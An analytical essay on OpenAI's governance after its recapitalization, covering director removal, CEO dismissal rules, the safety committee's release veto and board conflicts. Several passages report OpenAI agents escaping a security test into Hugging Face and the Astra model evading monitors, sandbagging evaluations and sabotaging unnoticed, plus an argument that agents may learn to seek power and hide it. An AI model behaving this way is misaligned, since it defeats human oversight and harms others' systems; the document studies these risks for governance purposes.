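At the recapitalization, the Foundation could lose such a vote only if about 90% of the other votes went against it. Dilution has since lowered the threshold to about 85%, which is still very hard to reach among shareholders that include employees, funds and technology companies.

At the recapitalization, the Foundation could protect its appointees as long as Microsoft didn't vote to remove them. The other owners held only 47% of the company between them, well short of the two thirds needed to remove a director. Microsoft's abstention would probably still be enough. If neither the Foundation nor Microsoft bought shares in the March round, they held about 45% between them after it, and blocking a removal takes only a little over a third.

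Shareholders who don't vote also help the Foundation. If the threshold is two thirds of all votes, every absent shareholder makes it harder to reach. If it is two thirds of the votes cast, each absence increases the Foundation's share of the total. Under this second rule, the Foundation could use its 26% of the shares to veto a proposal alone whenever fewer than about 70% of the other votes were cast.

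The Foundation's equity stake affects its control. If it sold all of its ordinary shares, holders of two thirds of the company's ordinary shares could remove three of the Foundation's appointees a year. If it sold half of its present stake, it would have about 11% left, and the other shareholders would need only 75% of their votes to remove a director.

Even if investors removed a director, they would not gain a seat. If they removed the three directors most willing to delay products for safety, the Foundation could appoint three more with the same views, and the investors would have to wait a year before removing them. The Foundation can also act faster, because it needs only a vote of its own board, while the investors have to organize a shareholder vote.

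The threat of removal probably matters most when the Foundation chooses candidates. A board that wanted to avoid a public fight might pass over a candidate nearly every investor would oppose, and no outsider would learn of it. *Not For Private Gain* concludes that any shareholder power to dismiss directors weakens the Foundation's control.

Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, made the opposite complaint about an earlier version of the plan, arguing that it would shield the business from the accountability that publicly traded companies owe their shareholders. Both complaints have some merit, because shareholders' power to remove directors by a two-thirds vote is weak compared with an ordinary company, where shareholders choose the board, but intrusive compared with OpenAI's old structure, where investors had no say.

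### Dismissing the chief executive

The Foundation can no longer directly dismiss the company's chief executive. *The OpenAI governance transition*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how the charity's board removed Altman in November 2023 by directing OpenAI GP, the entity through which it controlled the business, to dismiss him. The company's board now makes that decision, and it needs more than a simple majority to do so.

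OpenAI's bylaws from October 2025 require two thirds of the company's non-employee directors to dismiss the chief executive, according to *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (Drecksler, 2026). Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board could do so. The change became public in May 2026 during Musk v. Altman, the lawsuit in which Musk accused OpenAI of betraying its charitable purpose. David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified as an expert for Musk, had analyzed the bylaws.

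Altman is the only employee among the company's nine directors, so the two-thirds requirement applies to the other eight. Six of them must agree to remove him, so any three can keep him in office.

According to Drecksler's summary of the evidence, Schizer concluded in May, before Vélez and Vince joined, that Altman needed the support of only two other directors to stay. That is right if all seven of the company's directors at the time could vote, including Altman, because dismissing him would then have taken five votes. But if the rule counts only the six non-employee directors, dismissing him would have taken four votes, and he needed three allies.

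Here is how the new rule compares with a simple majority of the Foundation's board, on which Altman also has a vote:

| Date and rule | Votes needed to dismiss Altman | Allies Altman needs to stay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2026, majority of the Foundation's 8 directors | 5 | 3 |
| May 2026, two thirds of the company's 6 non-employee directors | 4 | 3 |
| Now, majority of the Foundation's 11 directors | 6 | 5 |
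| Now, two thirds of the company's 8 non-employee directors | 6 | 3 |

In May, the much-criticized rule gave Altman no more protection than the old one would have. The higher threshold made dismissal harder, but excluding Altman's own vote made it easier, and on boards of that size the two effects canceled out. Both boards have since grown, so the effects no longer balance, and Altman now needs three allies to block his dismissal, whereas the old rule would have required five.

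There is a reasonable case for a higher threshold. *The OpenAI governance transition* argues that a nonprofit board's ability to remove any executive instantly was unprecedented and helped make the old structure unstable. A company that has promised to spend tens of billions of dollars may not want a one-vote margin to decide who leads it. Drecksler counters that most corporate governance organizations regard supermajority rules as a way to entrench managers, and cites a 2024 finding by the shareholder advisory firm ISS that just over a third of large American companies still had them. That figure appears to cover supermajority rules in general, so it is weak evidence of how common this particular rule is.

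The Foundation might not be able to block an even stricter rule. Suppose the company's board changed the bylaws to require a unanimous vote of the non-employee directors to remove the chief executive. The Foundation would still appoint every director, so the company could argue that the change did not harm it as the holder of Class N stock and therefore did not need its approval. The Foundation would answer that the power to choose directors means much less if one director can protect the chief executive. It would have a better case if the rule also appeared in the governance guidelines, since every amendment to those needs the Foundation's consent.

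### Replacing the directors first

The Foundation can get around the two-thirds rule by changing who votes. Suppose five of the company's eight non-employee directors want to dismiss Altman. The vote fails because it needs six. The Foundation then replaces one of the other three with someone who favors dismissal, and the next vote succeeds by six to two. If the rule counts only directors in office, the Foundation could leave the seat empty, because five of the remaining seven would be enough.

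The same method works when the non-employee directors split four to four. All eight also sit on the Foundation's board, as does Altman. If they hold the same views there, the four who favor dismissal can reach six of the eleven votes with the support of Christiano and Zico Kolter, the only two Foundation directors without seats on the company's board. Six votes are enough to replace two of Altman's allies on the company's board, which then passes the dismissal by six to two.

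Altman would be safe with a fifth ally, because the other side would have only five votes on the Foundation's board. He would need the same number of allies under the old simple majority rule. The bylaw therefore gives the chief executive no lasting protection from a Foundation majority that is willing to replace directors, as long as the Foundation's board still acts by simple majority.

Having to replace directors first makes removing a chief executive slower and more visible. The directors must remove colleagues, find replacements willing to serve during a crisis, and then vote on the chief executive. Each step gives investors and employees time to organize, as they did within days in 2023. When OpenAI promised in May 2025 to keep the nonprofit in charge, Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) noted that a future nonprofit board could again dismiss the company's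 leaders, but only "in theory."

### Why choosing directors is a blunt tool

The Foundation appoints directors but can't simply tell them how to vote. Directors must use their own judgment under the duties in the company's certificate. On matters other than safety and security, those duties include considering shareholders' interests. Directors supervise management, and most decisions about how to build a model never reach them.

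Through appointments alone, the OpenAI Foundation is two steps away from the decision to release a model, since it chooses the directors who choose the chief executive. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for handling severe risks from its models, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model and recommends safeguards. As Stokel-Walker notes, the chief executive or a designee then makes the final decision on whether the model is safe enough to release. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can step in, but under a separate power.

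Employees well below the board also make many important decisions. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a security test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and the company patched it and resumed its tests three days later. A better board might have hired managers who would have acted differently, or insisted on stricter procedures months before, but replacing a director on June 27 could hardly have corrected the decision made that day.

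Appointing directors is a clumsy way to change one technical choice, even with plenty of warning. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain relayed a report that Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released, used a technique that made it smarter and cheaper to run but harder to monitor. Suppose the Foundation had learned of this early, disagreed with the tradeoff, and could use only its power over directors. It could have asked the company's directors to overrule management. If they refused, it could have replaced them and hoped the new directors would do so. If the chief executive resisted, the new board would have needed a two-thirds vote to appoint somebody else, and the training run might well have finished by then.

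The replacements would also have taken over the board's other decisions, including those on prices, acquisitions and data centers. A director who is right about monitoring may be wrong about all of these, and the Foundation can't remove a director's authority over one subject only. Removal is therefore a drastic response to any single mistake, and a company could drift far from its mission through a series of decisions, none of which seemed serious enough to replace directors over.

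The power is much better suited to setting a general direction. Over several years, the Foundation could build a board that asked harder questions, paid executives for meeting safety goals and chose a cautious successor to Altman. Directors who know the Foundation can replace them may also listen to it without being forced to. But this only works if the Foundation's board wants something different from the company's board, and nine of the Foundation's eleven directors currently sit on both.

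## The power to halt a release on safety grounds

The Foundation can halt the release of a dangerous model through its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of its own board. This is faster and more direct than replacing directors. The mission-only rule supports the committee by limiting what directors may consider when deciding safety questions. Both the committee's power and the rule depend on what counts as a safety question, which is defined in documents OpenAI has not published.

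### What the mission-only rule changes

Much of Delaware's corporation law consists of defaults that a company can change in its certificate of incorporation. Section 141(a), for instance, puts a company's business under the direction of its board unless the statute or the certificate provides otherwise. The California Attorney General's memorandum describes the mission-only rule as consistent with this section.

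The rule, a clause in the company's certificate, allows directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest." The operating agreement of OpenAI's previous commercial entity, a limited liability company, also put the mission ahead of profit. Not For Private Gain says the earlier priority covered the whole business, whereas the new one covers only safety and security.

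Suppose a release would earn shareholders $3 billion, bring the public $1 billion in benefits, and cause the public $2 billion in expected harm. A director who balances interests, as directors of public benefit corporations normally do, can add these up, find a net gain of $2 billion, and vote for the release, but could equally vote against it. Under the mission-only rule, the director must ignore the $3 billion and should vote no, because the release would cause the public a net loss of $1 billion.

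The public benefits of a release still count, because the mission is that AGI should benefit all of humanity, so this is different from putting safety first. If those benefits came to $2.5 billion in the example, the director should vote for the release despite the harm. The words "any other interest" also exclude the interests of employees, customers and other groups that the directors of a public benefit corporation would normally have to weigh. On a safety question, the directors can consider these people only as members of humanity.

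A director might still argue that the $3 billion would serve the mission by paying for safety research or keeping OpenAI ahead of a less careful rival. But the director would now have to show that this would do the public more than $1 billion of good, which is much harder than showing that shareholders would gain.

The rule governs directors' reasons, so a breach is hard to detect. A director can vote for a release with the share price in mind and cite the mission in the minutes. For important decisions, Not For Private Gain proposes that the attorneys general require a written record, made at the time, of how the SSC reached its conclusion. A director could still lie, but the committee would have to set out an argument that outsiders could check later.

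According to the memorandum, the rule applies to the company's directors and to the members of the SSC. The SSC's members already owe their whole duty to the mission as directors of the Foundation. But most of them also sit on the company's board, and the rule prevents them from claiming that they had to balance interests as company directors.

Not For Private Gain (2026) rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule about directors' reasoning, largely because OpenAI's agents escaped into Hugging Face's systems that summer. The escape is weak evidence of a breach, because employees made the decisions that have become public and nobody has shown that a director put shareholders' money ahead of the mission. It is better evidence that such a rule has little effect on decisions that never reach a director.

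### What the committee can do

Before the recapitalization, the charity managed the whole business, so a committee of its board could rely on that authority. The company is now a separate corporation with its own board, and one corporation's committee can't ordinarily give orders to another corporation. The memorandum therefore requires the Foundation and the company to sign a contract that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security.

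The SSC also reviews the company's safety and security practices in developing and deploying models. It can require measures to reduce any risk it finds, including halting a release.

An approval right requires the company to get the committee's agreement before releasing a model, so the committee would at least have to look at it. If the committee can only order a halt, the model goes out unless the committee acts in time, and a busy committee could miss a dangerous one. The memorandum grants both powers, but it limits the approval right to what is "consistent with current practice" before the recapitalization, and outsiders know little about that practice. In September 2024, Peters reported in *Openai independent safety board stop model releases* that company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for "major model releases" and that it could delay launches. That account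 does not make clear whether the committee had to approve every release or could only intervene.

The SSC can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Those thresholds come from the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI uses to assess whether a model has dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI research. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI then has to judge whether its safeguards reduce the risk enough for release.

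If the thresholds bound the committee, it would have little to do once management had decided that a model passed, and it could not act on dangers the framework leaves out. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the SSC, told the Associated Press that the committee's work covers "the entire swath of safety and security issues" (Fortune, 2025). On this reading, the committee could stop a chatbot that harmed its users' mental health, even if the chatbot was useless for making weapons.

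OpenAI also writes the Preparedness Framework and can rewrite it. In May 2026, it published a second one, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California and European Union rules. Not For Private Gain calls this a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. For instance, the newer framework says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input on its evaluations, and it mostly covers models released to outsiders. OpenAI faces penalties under California law of up to $1 million per violation if it breaks the newer framework, so it has a legal reason to take that one more seriously, even though it is weaker. The SSC can still insist on a stricter standard than either framework sets.

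OpenAI has not updated its Preparedness Framework to reflect the committee's powers. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found that the last update was in April 2025, although the company had promised to review the framework at least once a year. The framework did not mention that the Foundation and the company were separate entities, or that the SSC could demand safeguards and stop a deployment. An employee who followed it exactly might never learn that the committee could overrule the result. OpenAI had announced in August that it would revise the document.

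### The documents nobody outside can read

The SSC's authority comes from a written consent that the charity's board adopted on September 15, 2024. The memorandum quotes one phrase from it after the word "including," so the consent presumably contains more. OpenAI has not published the consent or the contract that creates the approval right. California's attorney general is entitled to a copy of the contract, so the uncertainty mainly affects the public.

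The public wording supports both a broad and a narrow reading of the committee's powers. The committee reviews the "development" of models as well as their deployment, which suggests that it can intervene long before a release. OpenAI also describes the committee as governing the safety and security practices "of all of OpenAI." But the approval right follows earlier practice, and the 2024 public account of that practice was about launches. Kolter's broad description is evidence of how he sees his job as chair, but if the company disagreed with him, the contract would govern.

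The Foundation and the company can also change these documents. The Foundation must notify California's attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority. The memorandum requires only that OpenAI provide material amendments to the contract "promptly," which could mean after they are made. It does not require the attorney general's consent in either case. The mission-only rule is better protected because it is in the company's certificate, while the approval right is in an agreement between two organizations with nearly the same directors. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the committee's contractual rights would survive a stock market listing, which the company's finance chief expects in 2027 or sooner.

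### The record of use

The best evidence that the committee uses its powers is Kolter's testimony in Musk v. Altman in May 2026. Kolter said that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models," and that on many other occasions its requests for information before its final review had also delayed a model. Kolter reported no pushback from the company.

So the committee has done more than approve whatever it received. The testimony also suggests that the company has to wait for the final review before releasing a model, because a request for more data would be unlikely to delay a release if the company could go ahead without answering it.

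It is less clear how strong this power is. In the quoted testimony, Kolter doesn't name the models or the risks, or say how long the delays lasted. A three-day delay to finish a test is very different from a three-month delay that lets a competitor launch first. The lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has never asked for anything expensive. Kolter was also testifying in a case where OpenAI had an interest in showing that its charity still had real authority. None of this makes the testimony unreliable, but two delays without a reported conflict are little evidence of what would happen in a serious disagreement.

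OpenAI's Astra models were a harder test a few months later. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. By September 1 it had concluded that Astra had reached that level, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen its safeguards, which it now judged sufficient under the Preparedness Framework. It released GPT-6 Astra on September 3.

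The SSC's power to go beyond the thresholds exists for cases like this. The framework was supposed to specify safeguards for Critical models before OpenAI built one. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had not yet added them and was improvising instead. The company had therefore designed the safeguards over the summer and then decided for itself that they were good enough.

Astra also had a weakness that a threshold for hacking ability doesn't measure. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the company's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, worked less well on Astra than on its predecessor. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage unnoticed. But OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor to break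 security restrictions. Given this evidence, a committee could reasonably have approved the release or asked for another month of work on monitoring.

Neither the September 1 post nor the safety overview mentions the SSC. Companies often leave internal approvals out of announcements, so the committee may have reviewed Astra thoroughly and approved it. If the approval right works as the memorandum describes, the committee must have approved the release in some form. But the public cannot tell whether the committee approved it carefully, approved it quickly, or never considered it.

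Later that month, OpenAI canceled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* quoted Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization." Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited the company for the decision but called it "seemingly unilateral" and argued that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it.

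The cancellation is good evidence that OpenAI's managers will sometimes give up a launch for safety, but it isn't evidence about the veto unless the committee was privately involved. The veto matters when managers want to release a model and the committee doesn't, and the only known examples of that are in Kolter's testimony.

### Which decisions the veto reaches

Many decisions that affect safety are not releases. The table below applies the public wording of the restructuring agreements to some of these decisions. The unpublished contract could change any of the answers except the first.

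| Decision | Does the veto reach it? |
| --- | --- |
| Releasing a model | Clearly |
| Using a model inside the company | Arguably, with a strong case |
| Pausing a training run | Arguably, with a strong case |
| Starting a training run | Arguably, with a weaker case |
| Signing a military contract | Arguably, as far as it affects safeguards |
| Setting the safety budget | Arguably for closing a safety team, but not for the total amount |
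| Buying computing power | No |
| Lobbying | No |

The memorandum covers the release of "models or AI systems," so the committee can also stop a new product based on an old model. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI added a section to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on "dots," always-on agents that run on Astra. The committee could have objected to the agents even if it had no remaining concerns about the model. It can also require milder measures than a halt, such as limiting a model's most dangerous abilities to approved testers. Its power to withdraw a model that people already use is a little less certain, because "halting the release" might refer only to the launch. But the committee can require measures that reduce a risk, and withdrawing a model is one such measure.

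A veto that covered only public releases would leave OpenAI free to run internally a model that it considered too unsafe for customers. In ordinary English, a company that uses a model only in its own offices hasn't released it, but it has deployed it, and the committee oversees deployment. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for internal use of a model like Astra, so it is hard to argue that internal use isn't a safety issue. This matters because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were in an internal test. ITPro notes that OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing GPT-6.1 Astra internally after canceling its release.

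The SSC's role in "model development" should cover training, and a pause is a natural example of a measure to reduce risk. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer. It restarted a large run on August 28, after introducing new security requirements. The restart needed the SSC's approval if its approval right is read broadly, but OpenAI doesn't mention the committee in its account of the restart.

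The case for a veto over starting an ordinary training run is weaker. When a run begins, nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do, and OpenAI starts many small experiments that a committee of part-time directors could not sensibly review. A power to pause a run is probably more useful, because the committee can use it once tests have found something alarming. This only works if somebody quickly tells the committee about those tests.

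**Military contracts.** OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon in February 2026, and Not For Private Gain has asked whether the SSC reviewed it. Supplying a model to the armed forces is a deployment, so the committee could reasonably demand tests of how often the model misidentifies targets, or object if the contract required weaker safeguards. But a critic might think the work betrays the mission even if the model does exactly what the military asks. The committee could veto the work on that ground only under a very broad idea of "safety".

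The agreements do not let the committee set the company's safety budget. It can indirectly make the company spend more by refusing to approve a model until the company has done more testing. This works better for funding tests of a finished model than for funding research that might take five years to produce results.

Closing a safety team looks more like an action "relating to safety and security." The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that OpenAI has broken up its preparedness team. It had earlier dissolved its teams for AGI readiness and superalignment, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. The preparedness team assessed the dangers that the SSC is supposed to judge. Because the committee has an approval right over safety practices, it has a strong claim to a say in who assesses those dangers, even though OpenAI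 may have had good reasons to move the work elsewhere.

A contract for data centers can determine how fast OpenAI develops new models over several years, yet it is an ordinary business decision. The company needs the Foundation's approval to sell material assets, but not to buy them. The directors can therefore consider shareholders' returns when they decide on such a contract. The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits* points out that much depends on how they balance those returns against the public benefit.

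The SSC has no evident power to stop the company from lobbying, because lobbying is not model development or deployment. Yet a campaign against a law that requires independent safety tests might affect more models than any single release. Not For Private Gain criticizes the mission-only rule for not explicitly covering lobbying either. But that rule applies to safety and security "issues", which is broader than the committee's powers over development and deployment. If the company's board voted on whether to oppose a safety law, there would be a reasonable argument that the directors could consider only the mission. The committee still couldn't block the result, and the board may never vote on most lobbying.

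### The lost right to govern AGI

Under OpenAI's old structure, the charity also had a right over AGI as a whole. In written testimony to the US Senate in 2023, Altman said AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern." Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, so the charity could have decided not to sell AGI at all if that seemed best for humanity.

The recapitalization ended both protections. The Foundation can now influence AGI only by choosing the company's directors and through the SSC's powers over safety and security. Microsoft's rights no longer exclude AGI.

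The Foundation's veto through the SSC is a poor replacement for the old charity's powers. The mission is to benefit all of humanity, but the veto only helps to prevent certain kinds of harm. Many of the most important questions about AGI are not about whether a system is safe to release. Suppose OpenAI builds a system that can do most office work, follows instructions reliably and passes every security test, and plans to sell it to a few large firms at a very high price. The old charity could have insisted on wider access, a lower price or no commercial sale. The SSC would have no obvious safety objection, and the company's directors could consider shareholders' profits when setting the price.

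After the recapitalization, Not For Private Gain called the loss of the old right "poignant," but accepted that the right might have been hard to reconcile with OpenAI's plans to go public. Investors would have been buying shares in a company that might have to hand over its most valuable product just as it succeeded.

The old right may also have been weaker in practice than it sounded, because somebody would have had to declare that OpenAI had built AGI when the company and Microsoft stood to lose an enormous amount from it. The charity never had to test whether it could do this. The question is no longer remote, since Altman said in August 2026 that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year.

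The veto also does not cover Microsoft, because the SSC oversees only the Foundation and its "controlled affiliates," and Microsoft is not one of them. The committee could try to stop OpenAI from handing over a dangerous new model by arguing that giving it to another company is a release. Once Microsoft has the technology, the committee has no power under the memorandum to tell Microsoft what to do with it.

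## Whether the overseers are independent, informed and staffed

The Foundation's board has eleven members. To stop a bad decision, they have to hear about it in time, understand it, and be willing to oppose a company that most of them also help run.

### Two boards with nearly the same members

When the recapitalization closed in October 2025, the Foundation had eight directors, and seven of them made up the company's entire board. Both boards have since grown, but the overlap has hardly changed:

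| Date | Foundation directors | Also on the company's board | Foundation only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | 8 | 7 (88%) | 1 |
| July 2026 | 10 | 9 (90%) | 1 |
| Since September 9, 2026 | 11 | 9 (82%) | 2 |

The restructuring agreements required a second Foundation-only director within a year, and Paul Christiano's appointment met that condition about seven weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard by critics of the company, calls this the bare minimum, which is fair as to the number of directors. But Christiano had not served on either board before, so unlike the existing directors, he has no past decisions of the company's board to defend.

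Nine directors sit on both boards. On matters other than safety and security, they must serve only the mission as Foundation directors but balance it with shareholders' returns as company directors. These duties are hardest to reconcile when the Foundation and the other shareholders are on opposite sides of a deal.

OpenAI's offer of a 5% stake to the US government could become such a deal. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI hasn't said whether it would issue new shares or transfer existing ones, which might include the Foundation's. New shares would cost the Foundation about $14 billion. Handing over its own shares would cost it about $62.5 billion at November's valuation, and the other shareholders would lose nothing. The nine should insist on new shares as Foundation directors, but as company directors they would have to consider investors who would much prefer that the Foundation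 hand over its own.

A smaller example dates from June 2026, when the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft also joined, apparently with company money. If OpenAI's business would otherwise have paid for membership, the Foundation saved the shareholders an expense. A Foundation director should ask about this before approving the grant, but nine of the eleven also sit on the board of the company that would benefit.

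The agreements try to manage the problem by requiring directors who serve on both boards to take annual training on their duties to each. But the company's chief compliance officer delivers the training with outside lawyers, so a company employee helps teach directors what they owe the Foundation. Not For Private Gain has also asked whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers, which would matter a great deal in a negotiation like the one over the government's stake.

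The overlap between the boards is also a problem even on safety, where the duties agree. If the Foundation's board examined whether the company's board had properly supervised model testing, nine people would be reviewing their own work. They might do it honestly, but they would be slower than an outsider to conclude that the directors had failed.

OpenAI says it chose overlapping boards so that the mission and commercial success advance together, and "to avoid fragmented governance." A good argument for this is that a separate Foundation board would depend on whatever the company chose to tell it, and might learn of a plan only after the company had signed the contracts. Directors who attend the company's meetings hear about plans early and can change them by asking questions, without needing a veto. Two boards with different members and different information could also spend a crisis arguing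 about the facts.

This argument is stronger for a few shared directors than for nine out of eleven. Three could carry information between the boards and leave the other eight free to judge it. Foundation directors can also attend the company's meetings as observers, without taking on a company director's duties, as the two Foundation-only directors do.

### Kolter and Christiano

Zico Kolter heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and studies AI safety and how well AI systems withstand attack. The agreements bar the SSC's chair from the company's board, so Kolter attends board meetings as a non-voting observer.

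Christiano has the same observer role and also joined the SSC. According to the OpenAI Foundation, Christiano led alignment research (research on making AI systems act as people intend) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training chatbots on people's judgments of their answers, and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Christiano is also a senior technical adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but will stay out of all its model evaluations and OpenAI-related work, so the government loses some of the expertise the Foundation gains.

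Christiano was unusually blunt for a new director about the reasons for joining. *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026) puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, which implies a risk of about 6% a year in the second and third years. Christiano presents these figures as rough personal beliefs and does not claim to have a model that produces them.

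The argument behind the numbers starts with the automation of AI research. OpenAI has predicted that AI might be able to do all of this work within 18 months, and Christiano thinks it could take anywhere from several months to several years. Automated researchers could improve AI, which would make those researchers better and more numerous. Christiano thinks that within six months this loop could produce more algorithmic progress than the field has made in nearly a decade, and that the result would be superintelligent systems. Developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which may teach the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. If developers build superintelligence before solving this problem, Christiano expects people to lose control of it permanently.

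Christiano doesn't think OpenAI or the rest of the industry is on track to make this risk acceptable, but believes OpenAI could reduce it significantly by improving its safeguards, slowing down where necessary and sharing evidence. According to the statement, joining is neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and the world should judge developers by behavior that outsiders can verify.

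People in the AI safety community disagreed about the appointment in comments on the statement. One critic, who had also been affiliated with OpenAI, argued that such affiliations had made safety researchers act with less integrity and would discourage Christiano from speaking honestly about AI companies. Another commenter thought it reasonable for some experts to give up some freedom to speak publicly in exchange for influence inside powerful institutions. Someone also asked about the agreement Christiano had signed on leaving OpenAI, which reportedly restricted criticism of the company. Christiano confirmed signing the standard agreement, disputed the commenter's account of its effect, and reported owning no OpenAI equity.

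The lack of equity helps, but the worry about candor is harder to dismiss. A director who learns of a danger usually can't publish it, so the public may find out that Christiano is dissatisfied only if Christiano resigns. But unlike an outside critic, Christiano can now raise the danger with people who have the power to act on it.

On the Foundation's full board, Kolter and Christiano need four of the nine shared directors to vote with them to reach a majority of six. The safety committee is much smaller. When Kolter joined it, OpenAI listed Altman and Taylor as members, so Altman, the chief executive, helped to oversee the safety of the models the company was releasing. By September 2024 it had become an independent committee of four. Quartz's *OpenAI's new safety committee has some suggestions* names them as Kolter, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. If all four still serve,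 Christiano makes five, and Kolter and Christiano need only one more vote for a majority, so Christiano's appointment changes the balance on the committee far more than on the full board, which appoints the company's directors.

The two other people who joined the Foundation's board in 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, come from a very different background, banking. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) describes them as the sort of directors a company recruits before it faces public investors. A company preparing to go public needs financial expertise, but it could have added two bankers to its own board without giving them votes on the charity's board.

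### Directors' business ties

In October 2025 OpenAI described every Foundation director except Altman as independent. Under the agreements, a majority of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's own board decides whether an outside relationship compromises a director. By the narrow test of who works for OpenAI, the company easily passes. Not For Private Gain applies a wider test and finds that six directors have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Adding the holdings listed in *OpenAI Report Card* gives the following picture:

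| Director | Ties |
| --- | --- |
| Sam Altman | More than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI; about $1.7 billion in the energy company Helion; shares in the chipmaker Cerebras |
| Bret Taylor | Chief executive of Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer; shares in Cerebras |
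| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Global Infrastructure Partners, a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centers |
| David Vélez | Chief executive of Nubank, an OpenAI customer |
| Robin Vince | Chief executive of BNY, an OpenAI customer |

That leaves Kolter, Christiano, Nakasone, Seligman and Sue Desmond-Hellmann without a listed tie. If all five voted together, they would be one vote short of a majority on the Foundation's board.

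Some of these ties are more worrying than others. A bank that uses OpenAI's models wants them to be cheap and reliable, and has reason to fear a model that leaks data or breaks into computer systems. Its chief executive may hesitate to offend a useful supplier, but gains little from a reckless release. Taylor's tie to Sierra is more worrying because a delayed model could hold up Sierra's products, though safer models would presumably help Sierra too. Owners of chip, power and data-center companies have the clearest conflict. They profit when OpenAI buys more computing power, so any slowdown in AI development threatens their investments.

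The best documented potential conflict of interest involves the chipmaker Cerebras. *OpenAI Report Card* links to filings from Musk v. Altman and reports that OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras about two months after the restructuring agreements. Altman, D'Angelo and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, all owned shares in the company. D'Angelo was also on the safety committee, which can delay models, in 2024. If he still serves on it and still owns the shares, he has a financial interest in a company that sells the chips to run those models.

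EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of nonprofits, wrote to California's attorney general that the shareholdings were "evidence of self-dealing," according to ArcaMax. It argued that they triggered OpenAI's disclosure policy and the procedure in California law for approving transactions in which a charity's directors have a financial interest. The claim about California law is less certain than the one about the policy, because OpenAI's business, not the charity, presumably signed the contract. The shareholdings don't show that OpenAI paid too much or that the chips were a bad choice.

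Altman's reply to the wider criticism is recusal, or staying out of decisions in which one has a personal interest. The list of his investments came up in court in May 2026. Dunya News' *OpenAI says no user data breached after security issue with open-source library* reports that Altman described withdrawing from key discussions with companies he had invested in. The same month, a US House committee asked him about OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies, and ten state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine OpenAI's documents before any stock market listing.

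Recusal works reasonably well for a single contract. Altman can leave the room while other people decide whether to buy electricity from Helion and at what price, although employees negotiating the deal will still know that their chief executive owns part of the seller. Recusal doesn't work for the company's general direction. A decision to train larger models increases the demand for electricity, chips and data centers, and a chief executive can't stay out of every decision about how fast to grow.

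The agreements also reserve the company board's audit, pay and nominations committees for independent directors. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation that the committees existed, although Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO* had reported in July that Vince would chair the audit committee. If that report is accurate, the company's board has presumably decided that BNY's business with OpenAI doesn't compromise Vince's independence. That decision may well be right, but OpenAI hasn't published the details of its policy on conflicts, so outsiders can't check what standard the board used.

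### What the Foundation can find out

Kolter has full rights to observe the company's board meetings, but the directors mostly hear what managers decide to bring them. If managers haven't noticed a problem or don't think it's serious, Kolter won't learn about it by observing.

A contract called the Support and Services Agreement also requires the company to provide, at no cost, the personnel and resources the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. OpenAI hasn't published the contract, so the public can't see how much access it gives the safety committee to OpenAI's models and researchers. If the Foundation has the final say on what it reasonably needs, a lack of staff is its own choice. If the company can refuse a request, the company's board, which includes nine of the Foundation's eleven directors, oversees the refusal.

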